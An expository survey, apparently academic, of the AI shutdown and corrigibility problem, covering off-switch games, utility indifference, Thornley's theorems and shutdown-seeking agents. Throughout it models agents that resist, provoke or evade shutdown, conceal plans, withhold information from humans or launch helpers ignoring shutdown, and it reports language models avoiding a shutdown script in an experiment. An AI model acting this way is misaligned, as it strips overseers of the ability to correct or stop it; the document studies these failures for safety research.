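The theorem also assumes that asking is free, that the game has one round, and that the robot can learn about U_a only from the human. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examine the first two assumptions. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a wider family of games in which a robot learns a human's goals from their behaviour.)

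If asking takes up more of the human's time and attention than it is worth, the robot acts without asking. In the running example, this happens when the value of that time and attention is above 4. Freedman and Gleave are not sure that this is a fault. A household robot that asked permission before touching each couch cushion would be useless, and one that acts without asking on minor matters but stops when told to may be preferable.

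Ignoring a command to stop is more worrying, and it can happen when the game has many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds, action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1. The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that a is bad, but shutting down would forfeit 99 chances to do something better. If the robot carries out shutdown commands itself, it does better to ignore this one, sit idle for the rest of the round and propose b in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait". A human who might want b would say "wait", so the robot can now infer from a shutdown command that it has nothing useful left to do.

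Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is a limitation. A robot with another source of evidence might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time, and the robot could run a test that is right 90% of the time, but only if it disabled the switch first. The formula 10q − 4 gives 5 for the test and 4 for the human, so the robot disables the switch. A robot that has already learned all it can may have no uncertainty left for the human to resolve, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference.

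Waiting can also lead to losses when there are other robots. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still defer together. In the running example, a robot loses its incentive to defer if it expects a rival to act first and being second would reduce its human's payoff by more than 4.

### When the robot has the wrong model

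The theorem shows that waiting is best by the robot's own estimate. If the human is rational, a moderately wrong estimate does no harm, because the robot waits as long as it thinks the action might be bad. But suppose the robot is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, and the human is right 99% of the time. The robot values waiting at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.9.

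In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs a series of games around such errors. In the first, the robot can take a safe option worth 1 to the human, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it count the −50 as +54. A robot with the error takes the risky option whatever the human says, because it counts the result as either 2 or 54, both better than 1. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since the human can never gain more than 2, they would be better off not using the robot.

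Adding a shutdown command that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Hard-coding the robot to obey does help. The human asks for the safe option and shuts the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy yields 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.9.

The hard-coded command fails, however, if the robot can prevent the human from giving it. Carey tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down and produce nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the button's parts are useful for something else.

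Carey objects more broadly that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed. A robot that defers because its beliefs about human values are right gives no protection against errors in those beliefs. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on an entire prior and reward function.

### Deferring is not the same as learning

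Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. I. J. Good's version of 1967 compares choosing now with learning which of several events E is true and then choosing:

Σ_E P(E) · max_f E[f | E] ≥ max_f E[f]

The left side is the expected utility of choosing the best act f after learning, averaged over what the agent might learn. The right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now. The inequality holds if the agent maximises expected utility, loses no utility through the process of learning, and is certain to update by conditionalisation, which means replacing P(s) with P(s | E) on learning E.

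Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that real agents may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes violates the independence axiom and may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probability instead of exact numbers may refuse it too. Designers might want either kind, since many people are cautious in the same ways. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable, and an agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly will sometimes maximise expected utility by staying ignorant.

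This argument is weaker against the original game than it first appears. When a rational human's decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting for every value of U_a, so even a robot that considers only the worst case has no reason to bypass the human. Aversion to information becomes a problem when the robot decides for itself after hearing the human's answer, or when that answer may be wrong.

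Neth's second argument concerns wrong answers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she approves 90% of the time and the hotel is then worth 45 on average. Now suppose that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of what she wants, because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception. Asking is then worth

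0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 if ε is above about 1.2%.

Rob satisfies all of Good's conditions here, so he would lose nothing by listening to Alice's answer if he could then choose freely. But deferring also takes away the option of booking after she says no. At ε = 0.02, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said.

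How much human error Rob can tolerate and still defer depends on which decisions the errors affect. In Neth's model, errors are equally likely whatever the stakes. If Alice is noisily rational instead, with β = 1, she answers wrongly about 1.4% of the time, which is above Neth's threshold. But nearly all her mistakes occur when the hotel is worth close to nothing to her, so asking is still worth about 40.48 and Rob asks. Errors from lies and self-deception may not be concentrated in low-stakes cases, since people may be least candid about what matters most to them.

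Neth accepts that if Alice's answers are unreliable, Rob's refusal to defer to her looks reasonable when his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is probably just as hard. Neth concludes that interesting safety guarantees depend on strong assumptions about agents, which may not hold for real systems, while proofs from weaker assumptions apply widely but show little.

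### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the AI assistant each see only part of the situation. Their main example is the File Deletion Game. The human wants to delete some files and knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

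| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human on version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average. The human on version 2.0 should agree, since running the code is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the human's replies stay the same but the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code is then worth 3 or −1, and modern code is worth 0 or 5. The expected payoff is 7/4, higher than for any other pair of policies. The assistant bypasses a rational human who shares its goal, because that human would stop legacy code on the system where it works and allow it on the system where it doesn't.

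With a one-word message about the code, the human could make the right decision in all four cases, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always wait without loss if it can tell the human everything it observes, or if the human already knows it. An assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask.

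Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, one type of code is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and the other is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, with an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant does best by running the first type of code without asking and waiting with the second. This gives an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting.

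An assistant can also become less deferential when it has less information, or when it can send more messages but still not enough to report everything it sees. Garber and colleagues construct cases where one more message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. If both sides play optimally, payoffs never fall in these cases, so a designer who looked only at payoffs would see an improvement.

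### Controlling what the human sees

An assistant can influence the shutdown decision without touching the switch. Garber and colleagues show that if the human ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals, extra information can make the human's choices worse, so the assistant may gain by giving them less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three such incentives in a broader class of games with shared payoffs.

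The first reason to hide information comes from the assistant's private knowledge. A human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips, and will install one. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but can't tell the human, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones from the list. If it could send messages freely, it would not need to hide anything.

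An assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In another example, a human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as though it specialises in graphics chips, so that the human's choice will reveal which type they prefer for later jobs. Two-way communication removes this incentive too.

The third incentive comes from human error and exists even if neither side has private information. Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, an average of 4. The manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. For a noisily rational human with β = 1, the expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The human chooses more carelessly when the manual shows that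 the difference is small, so the assistant does better to withhold the manual.

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference, not deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. That defence doesn't apply if the human doesn't know the policy, and many users won't. The same incentives could affect how a waiting robot describes its plan. If an alarming but harmless detail would make the human press the off switch by mistake, the robot has a reason to leave it out.

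*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds to the partially observable game by giving the assistant several goals in strict order of priority, with deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness and avoiding large side effects all ranked above the task. The paper proves that such an assistant defers in a single round, and bounds the probability of a violation over many rounds when the assistant has learned these goals imperfectly. The assistant no longer has to be uncertain about what the human wants in order to defer, because the designer has made deference valuable in itself.

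### What shared payoffs exclude

In the games with shared payoffs, the robot can have an incentive to bypass the human, withhold information or shape what the human sees. But it can't benefit from manipulation at the human's expense, because both receive the same payoff. If the robot in the running example convinced the human that every action is good, the human would never press the off switch. Waiting would then be worth 2 instead of 6, so the robot would lose 4 by lying.

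A robot with its own goal has the opposite incentive. If it makes 10 paperclips whenever it carries out the action, regardless of U_a, it averages 6 by waiting for an undeceived human and gets 10 by either deceiving the human or disabling the switch. Threats and bribes are also pointless for a robot that shares the human's payoffs and has an accurate model of them, but may be useful to one that doesn't.

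Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may be objectionable even when it maximises the human's own payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. The table for the File Deletion Game, for example, gives no value to being asked.

The games also exclude any incentive for the robot to change what the human wants, which shared payoffs alone would not do. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might gain by making her preferences easier to satisfy. In the off-switch game, this can't happen because U_a is fixed before the robot moves. If the robot could instead make the human value the action at +10 in every case, both would receive 10, compared with 6 from an honest proposal and a free decision.

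## The shutdown decision as part of the consequence

In the off-switch game, a press of the switch matters to the robot only as evidence that its plan is bad. In a consequence model, the agent has preferences about shutdown itself, and the designer can try to choose how much it values being shut down.

### How much a shutdown should be worth

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) give the pressing of the shutdown button two roles in the same model. The agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The observation o has a probability p(o; a₁) that depends on the first action, and it is also an argument of the agent's utility function, U(a₁, o, a₂). If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N, the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want. If somebody presses it, U is c_high for shutting down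 and a lower number, c_low, for doing anything else.

Because c_high is larger than c_low, the agent always obeys a press. Whether it tries to influence the press depends on how large c_high is. Suppose that its default action is worth v if nobody presses, and that the chance of nobody pressing is then q. A manipulative action costs χ, which the agent pays only if nobody presses, and raises that chance by δ. Writing c for c_high, the expected utilities are

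Default: qv + (1 − q)c

Prevent: (q + δ)(v − χ) + (1 − q − δ)c

The agent prefers preventing the press to the default when c < v − χ − qχ/δ. So for any such manipulative action, some values of c_high are low enough to make it worthwhile, which is the first theorem of Soares and colleagues. Their second theorem is the corresponding result for causing a press. If an action lowers v by χ and raises the chance of a press by ε, the agent prefers it to the default when c > v − χ + qχ/ε, so a high enough c makes the action worthwhile.

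The paperclip agent fits this model if a press replaces its interest in clips with a fixed payoff c. As before, the action Provoke makes a press certain, and it would reduce the number of clips by one if nobody pressed.

| | Chance of a press | Clips if nobody presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 + 0.9c |
| Resist | 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 + 0.1c |
| Provoke | 1 | 2 | c |

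Resist beats Allow if c is below 1.875, and Provoke beats Allow if c is above 3. If the agent loses a tenth of a clip by manipulating, instead of a whole one, the lower threshold rises to about 2.89. The upper one stays at 3, because an agent that makes a press certain never incurs this loss. When the loss is small, almost any value of c gives the agent a reason to interfere, as with the constant k for early stops.

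Soares and colleagues suggest setting c_high equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button, which is 3 in this example. Resist is then worse than Allow, and Provoke is exactly as good as Allow. Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference develops this idea. Soares and colleagues consider too high a value potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

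Their two inequalities don't define manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to ensure that a program it launches will also obey shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the shutdown button. The numbers would be the same if the agent had deceived them instead.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks which preferences lead to this behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a utility function. In his shutdown-influencing states, the agent has three options:

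- Leave the button alone, in which case the probability of a press is g.
- Prevent, which lowers it to f.
- Cause, which raises it to h.

These actions change nothing else. Given that somebody presses, the agent's prospects are the same whichever action it took, and likewise if nobody presses. Call these two prospects Pressed and Unpressed. The First Theorem assumes six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
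- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out which lottery each action leads to.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
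- Transitivity.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

By Backward Induction, the agent treats each action as a lottery over Pressed and Unpressed. The versions of Pressed that follow the three actions differ only in the record of what the agent did, as do the versions of Unpressed, and the two indifference conditions make that record irrelevant. So the agent is in effect choosing between an f, a g and an h chance of Pressed. If it prefers Unpressed, then Prevent is its favourite action by Better Chances and Transitivity, and it reliably chooses Prevent. If it prefers Pressed, it reliably chooses Cause.

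Any agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms satisfies the last three conditions. Better Chances and the condition on shifted probabilities follow from the independence axiom, and Option Set Independence holds because the agent has a single ranking of lotteries. The paperclip agent satisfies Option Set Independence even though its choice switched from Allow to Hurry when it gained a means of resisting. The human reacted to the agent's new option, which changed the lottery that Allow led to, but the agent's ranking of lotteries stayed the same.

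The agent therefore interferes with the button because it meets consistency conditions that are hard to give up. An agent that violated Better Chances might prefer three clips to one but not prefer a 90% chance of three clips to a 10% chance. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead.

The First Theorem has no consequences for an agent with no preference between Pressed and Unpressed. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom lack a preference between them if its preferences are complete. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must be exactly indifferent, so by transitivity it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. If it always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, each short run can be exactly as good as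 at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long one.

Resisting usually uses up time or resources, as it does for the paperclip agent, and the First Theorem leaves this use out. The Third Theorem accounts for it through patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. Given a long run L, a patient agent prefers L to some version L⁻ with a little more at an early step and much less at a later one. It also prefers some version L⁺, with a little less early and much more later, to L. Let S be a run that starts like L but ends in shutdown before the later step. If L is at least as good as S, then L⁺ is better than S, and the agent would accept an early loss to avoid the shutdown. If S is at least as good as L, then S is better than L⁻, and the agent would give up an early gain to bring the shutdown about. Completeness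 guarantees that at least one of these two comparisons between L and S holds.

For instance, a fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first. If the agent is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one more step in which it discovers nothing, it would also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. A more patient agent would give up more facts. Developers could train impatient agents instead, but impatience makes an agent less useful.

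### Giving up completeness

An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between a short run and a long one without being indifferent between them. Savage tested for indifference by asking whether a small bonus would tip the choice, and for this agent it would not. The fact-finding agent could therefore lack a preference in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length.

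Better Chances implies that an agent with no preference between Pressed and Unpressed also has no preference between Leave, Prevent and Cause. This removes its reason to interfere with the button but gives it no reason to leave the button alone, so its designers still have to decide what it does when it has no preference. Thornley had begun exploring this approach when he published the theorems, and it led to the POST proposal.

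### Giving obedience absolute priority

Another option is to give up continuity, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying a shutdown command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* arrives at this by ruling out a simpler approach. In its model, the human tells the robot to shut down or stay on, and the robot then chooses whether to shut down and how to do its task. The paper assumes that the value of obeying and the value of the task don't depend on each other, so utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. The robot will always obey only if the shutdown part depends on the command, giving a bonus for doing what the human said.

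A finite bonus for obeying fails once the agent can gain more by disobeying. Suppose the paperclip agent gets 5 units of utility for obeying, while disobeying lets it run for n more steps and make 2 clips in each. It obeys if n is 1 or 2 and disobeys if n is 3 or more. A designer who doesn't know how much work the agent might take on can't be sure that any finite bonus is large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because it makes every obedient option infinitely good, so the agent can't choose between them.

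The paper's solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares options by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. Suppose L is obeying and making ten clips, M is obeying and making none, and N is disobeying and making a thousand. The robot prefers L to M and M to N. Continuity requires some mixture of L and N to be better than M, but every such mixture includes a chance of disobeying, so the robot prefers M to all of them.

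The agent would therefore give up any number of clips to reduce the chance of disobedience by one in a billion. The paper recognises that vaguer rules have this difficulty. For example, a robot whose first rule was never to kill might refuse to drive out for a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. The paper argues that a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid most such problems, as long as something else can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot turns off.

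Learning the ranking from human choices is also risky. If the training data leave out what the human had commanded, the robot learns only whether people chose shutdown more often than not, and it acts on that regardless of what they tell it to do. The paper therefore argues for building in the priority on obedience and letting the robot learn only the value of tasks.

This model doesn't cover manipulation, because its robot can't influence the command. Suppose the paperclip agent gives obedience absolute priority but can still choose Resist beforehand to make a press less likely. It will stop if anyone presses, so Allow and Resist tie on obedience, and it chooses between them by the expected number of clips. That number is 1.8 for Resist and 1.2 for Allow, so the agent resists even though it is perfectly obedient. The First Theorem implies the same whenever the agent loses nothing by manipulating,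 since the theorem doesn't assume continuity.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a separate value for the switch. The assistant scores +1 for waiting for permission and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. It loses points if it changes the predicted chance that the off switch works, makes a false statement or causes large side effects. Its task score lies between −B and B. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these five scores, with decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. Compared with waiting, acting without permission loses 2α₁ and gains at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, so the assistant waits as long as 2α₁ is larger.

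A weighted sum of bounded scores is an ordinary utility function and satisfies continuity, although the paper calls this ranking lexicographic. Deference comes first only because the designer has capped the value of the task. The cap avoids an infinite aversion to tiny risks, but it means the design isn't an example of what giving up continuity can achieve. The paper also proves that, across a class of problems where the agent can tamper with its rewards, no single reward function produces all five properties that Soares and colleagues want. The weighted sum is a single number too, so the design's advantage has to come from what it rewards.

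The cap is less help over many rounds, because small later gains can add up. Let γ be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The paper's multi-round theorem requires the margin by which each safety score outweighs the scores below it to exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

The margin for side effects is at most α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, the expression is greater than 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), so the theorem can apply only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 1/9, 101 facts in the next step are worth about 11 now, so the agent would rather have 50 immediately. An agent with that preference doesn't meet the low standard of usefulness in Thornley's example. An assistant with these values and a higher γ might still behave well, but the proof doesn't cover it.

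### Making the agent averse to tampering

Valuing the switch for its own sake violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which Thornley calls a natural condition to drop. The simplest way to drop it is to subtract a penalty from the agent's utility whenever it interferes. Suppose resisting takes no resources, and the agent makes 1 clip if it stops early and L clips if it stops late. Cutting the chance of an early stop from 0.9 to 0.1 then gains the agent 0.8(L − 1) clips on average. A penalty of 2 clips is enough to deter resistance when L is 3, but not when L is above 3.5.

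Thornley doubts that training could produce a reliable aversion, partly for this reason. An unusually good opportunity after deployment might outweigh an aversion that was strong enough in training, and developers can't yet measure how strong an agent's aversions are. A capped or lexicographic utility would solve this if developers knew how to install one.

The other doubt is whether the aversion would extend to every way of avoiding shutdown. An agent rewarded for not blocking the button could still hide behaviour that people would dislike, put forward misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. Training against each of these might leave it with separate aversions to them and none to other methods. The *Core Safety Values* design has a similar weakness. Its score for the switch depends on whether a shutdown command would work, so talking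 the human out of giving one doesn't lower the score. Its ban on false statements doesn't cover misleading truths, so those are left to the penalty for side effects, which depends on which effects the designer chooses to measure.

Soares and colleagues object to penalties altogether. If an agent would gain from deceiving its programmers were it not for a penalty, it has an incentive to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build an agent that runs this search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to fix a toaster that burns the bread.

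### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, keep the usual axioms and make shutdown the agent's only final goal. In the 2015 model, this amounts to a very high c_high. Such an agent prefers Pressed to Unpressed and would choose Cause at once, so its designers make shutdown hard to reach. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open, and offer the agent access in return for finishing its work. If the agent learns to hack before then, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal serves as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

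Goldstein and Robinson see other advantages too. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. An agent that has made a thousand paperclips may keep using resources to become more certain that it has made enough, but one that has shut down can't keep checking. Training could also go wrong. The agent might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. If it wants only a temporary shutdown and has some second goal, it might first set up defences against being disabled while it is off.

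This proposal gives up the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed, so it has to answer the worry that an agent might deliberately do harm to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulating people into shutting the AI down is a less serious problem than it looks. They say an agent that tried to disempower humanity before shutting down would risk being blocked, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable. People who noticed the plan could also let it shut down.

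Shutting down an agent because it makes a threat would end the danger, but it would also give the agent what it wanted before it had done the work. If finishing the work leads to shutdown with probability 0.95 and a credible threat leads to it with probability 0.99, an agent that cares only about being shut down makes the threat. Designers would need to make honest work the surest way to be shut down, even for an agent with abilities they hadn't foreseen.

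### Resisting unasked, complying when asked

The First Theorem is about what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad thinks this leaves out something important, because people usually ask. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it. Once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it, and does. Thorstad therefore adds a step to the model in which a human may or may not request a shutdown before the agent chooses between Leave, Prevent and Cause.

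The request could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters may come to prefer Pressed to Unpressed. Thornley's conditions can all still hold, in which case the First Theorem implies that the agent will seek shutdown. Second, the request becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes won't be indifferent between complying with a request and resisting it, even if it is indifferent to resisting when nobody has asked. If free resistance gains the paperclip agent 1.6 clips, but resisting after a request loses it 2 units of utility, it will resist only when nobody has asked.

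Evidence that carrying on would be harmful has no effect on an agent that doesn't care about the harm, and a request to stop may give such an agent more to gain by resisting. If the agent can cut the probability that the button is pressed to 0.1, resisting gains it 2(g − 0.1) clips, where g is the probability if it does nothing. A request that raises g from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles the gain, from 0.8 to 1.6. Thorstad accepts that his argument fails for agents with little concern for human preferences, but replies that anyone who expects such agents must argue for that separately. He is disputing the claim that it is hard to build useful agents that would let people shut them down to avert an existential catastrophe. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents always do what people want, which Thorstad considers much weaker than showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic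 request to stop.

Some evidence from language models fits the distinction. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown should come before anything else. Most models also resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it came from the user.

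Thornley's doubts about training apply less to training an agent to comply with requests than to training it to be averse to tampering. A request is a definite event, and developers can usually see whether the agent complied, so they have less reason to fear that it has learned only a list of special cases. His doubt about whether the trained disposition would be strong enough remains, because an agent that usually complies might make an exception when enough is at stake.

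The doubt about generality also applies before any request is made. In Thorstad's model, the human decides whether to make a request before the agent acts. Suppose the agent can first hide its plans, which cuts the chance of a request from 0.9 to 0.1, and that it always complies when asked, making 1 clip if it stops and 3 if it doesn't. Openness then yields 1.2 clips on average and concealment 2.8, so the agent conceals its plans without ever disobeying a request. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not prevent requests, but a preference for complying with them doesn't meet that requirement. The agent would also need to object to every way of keeping people from asking, and those are as varied as the ways of tampering with a button. An agent with a broad respect for human wishes might have that objection, so the disagreement is ultimately about how likely ordinary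 training is to produce such respect.

### Constant acts

The models of Soares, Thornley and Thorstad use probabilities that depend on the agent's action. In Savage's theory, putting shutdown into the consequences runs into the problem of constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state. The constant act for "one clip, then shut down by the human" would have to produce that result even when nobody presses the button. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) considers hypothetical options harmless because adding them needn't change the agent's preferences among the options it already had.

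Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, are more troubled by impossible acts, and find one in Savage's example. A constant act for "six-egg omelet" would have to make a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Replacing each consequence with a sum of money of equal value would avoid this problem, but they think it would defeat the purpose of a theory meant to apply to more than gambles for money. A designer testing an agent's preferences would have a more practical problem, since nobody can offer the agent an impossible act and see whether it accepts.

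Their remedy needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. For the paperclip agent, these could be a delivery of ten clips from a warehouse and no delivery, since neither depends on whether anyone presses. Savage's own method can then derive the agent's probabilities from its bets between the two. Let the delivery have utility 1 and no delivery utility 0. The agent is then offered an act that results in "one clip, then shut down by the human" if somebody presses and no delivery if nobody does. Suppose it thinks a press has probability 0.5, and is indifferent between this act and a bet that brings the delivery with probability 0.2. The consequence then has utility 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, given a press, and nobody has to imagine the consequence happening without a press to work this out.

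In general, the utility of x in an event P is

u(P, x) = U(x if P, the worse constant act otherwise) / μ(P)

where μ(P) is the agent's probability for P, and U is the utility of a whole act, measured by the probability of an equally good bet on the better constant act. (If an act is better or worse than both constant acts, the scale can be extended.) This works for any consequence that some act could produce with a probability above 0, provided that each act has only finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, argue that real decisions never need more. They consider the result more realistic because the agent no longer has to weigh physical impossibilities against everyday situations.

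The drawback is that the utility of a consequence may now depend on the event in which it occurs. Two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities may therefore not be equally good, although Savage's theory requires them to be. The method also assumes that the warehouse clips matter equally to the agent whether or not anybody presses the button. The agent's bets can't confirm this assumption when utility is state-dependent.

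Gaifman and Liu still assign each event a single probability, whatever the agent does. If the agent can influence the press, the modeller therefore has to use the human's possible responses as states or switch to lotteries. The constant-act problem doesn't arise with lotteries. If a lottery gives "shut down by the human" with probability 1, the press is certain to happen, so there is no shutdown without a press. The paperclip agent can bring this about by choosing Provoke.

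## Agents built to disregard their influence on the button

The chance-state model predicts that the paperclip agent will allow shutdown, because the model gives an early stop the same probability whatever the agent does. That prediction is wrong for an agent that can affect the button. A designer could try to make it true by building an agent that knows it can affect the button but chooses as if it couldn't. Of the four designs that attempt this, three lead the agent to make bad bets on its own shutdown, and the fourth can give it circular preferences.

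### Compensating the agent for a press

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. Someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. Ordinarily the AI would first try to take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as getting away with its plan, it would probably leave both alone, since a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail.

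Armstrong produces this indifference by correcting the AI's utility function u. Let X be a random event that sets off the explosives if X = 1 and does nothing if X = 0. Among all the worlds that share one history up to X, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if X = 1 and U₀ its expected utility if X = 0. The corrected function v is

v = u, if X = 0

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if X = 1

When X = 1, the expected value of v is therefore U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as when X = 0, so the probability of X does not affect the AI's decisions.

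For the paperclip agent, let X = 1 be an early stop. After Allow, the agent makes 1 clip if it stops early and 3 if it stops late, so the correction adds 2 to the value of an early stop. After Resist, it makes 0 clips if it stops early and 2 if it stops late, so the correction is again 2. Allow is now worth 3 and Resist 2, whatever the chance of an early stop, so the agent chooses Allow. In the earlier example, the constant k removed the incentive to manipulate only when it was exactly 2. Here the agent recalculates the correction for each history, so it stays correct when the clip counts change.

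Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant and partly because an AI that found X = 0 impossible would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to their model, where pressing the button switches the agent from a normal goal to a shutdown goal. The compensation is then the agent's expected utility from its normal goal minus its expected utility from its shutdown goal.

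Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets out an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that this minus sign causes a problem. Suppose the agent can launch a helper program that makes one extra clip but ignores shutdown commands. If the button is pressed, a helper that keeps running is bad by the standard of the shutdown goal. But the agent's compensation rises by exactly as much as its expected score on that goal falls, so this harm doesn't affect its choice. It compares only the 4 clips it gets with the helper and the 3 it gets without it if nobody presses, so it launches the helper. It would delete its own shutdown code for a similar gain. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that such an agent needn't make sure it receives the correct instruction.

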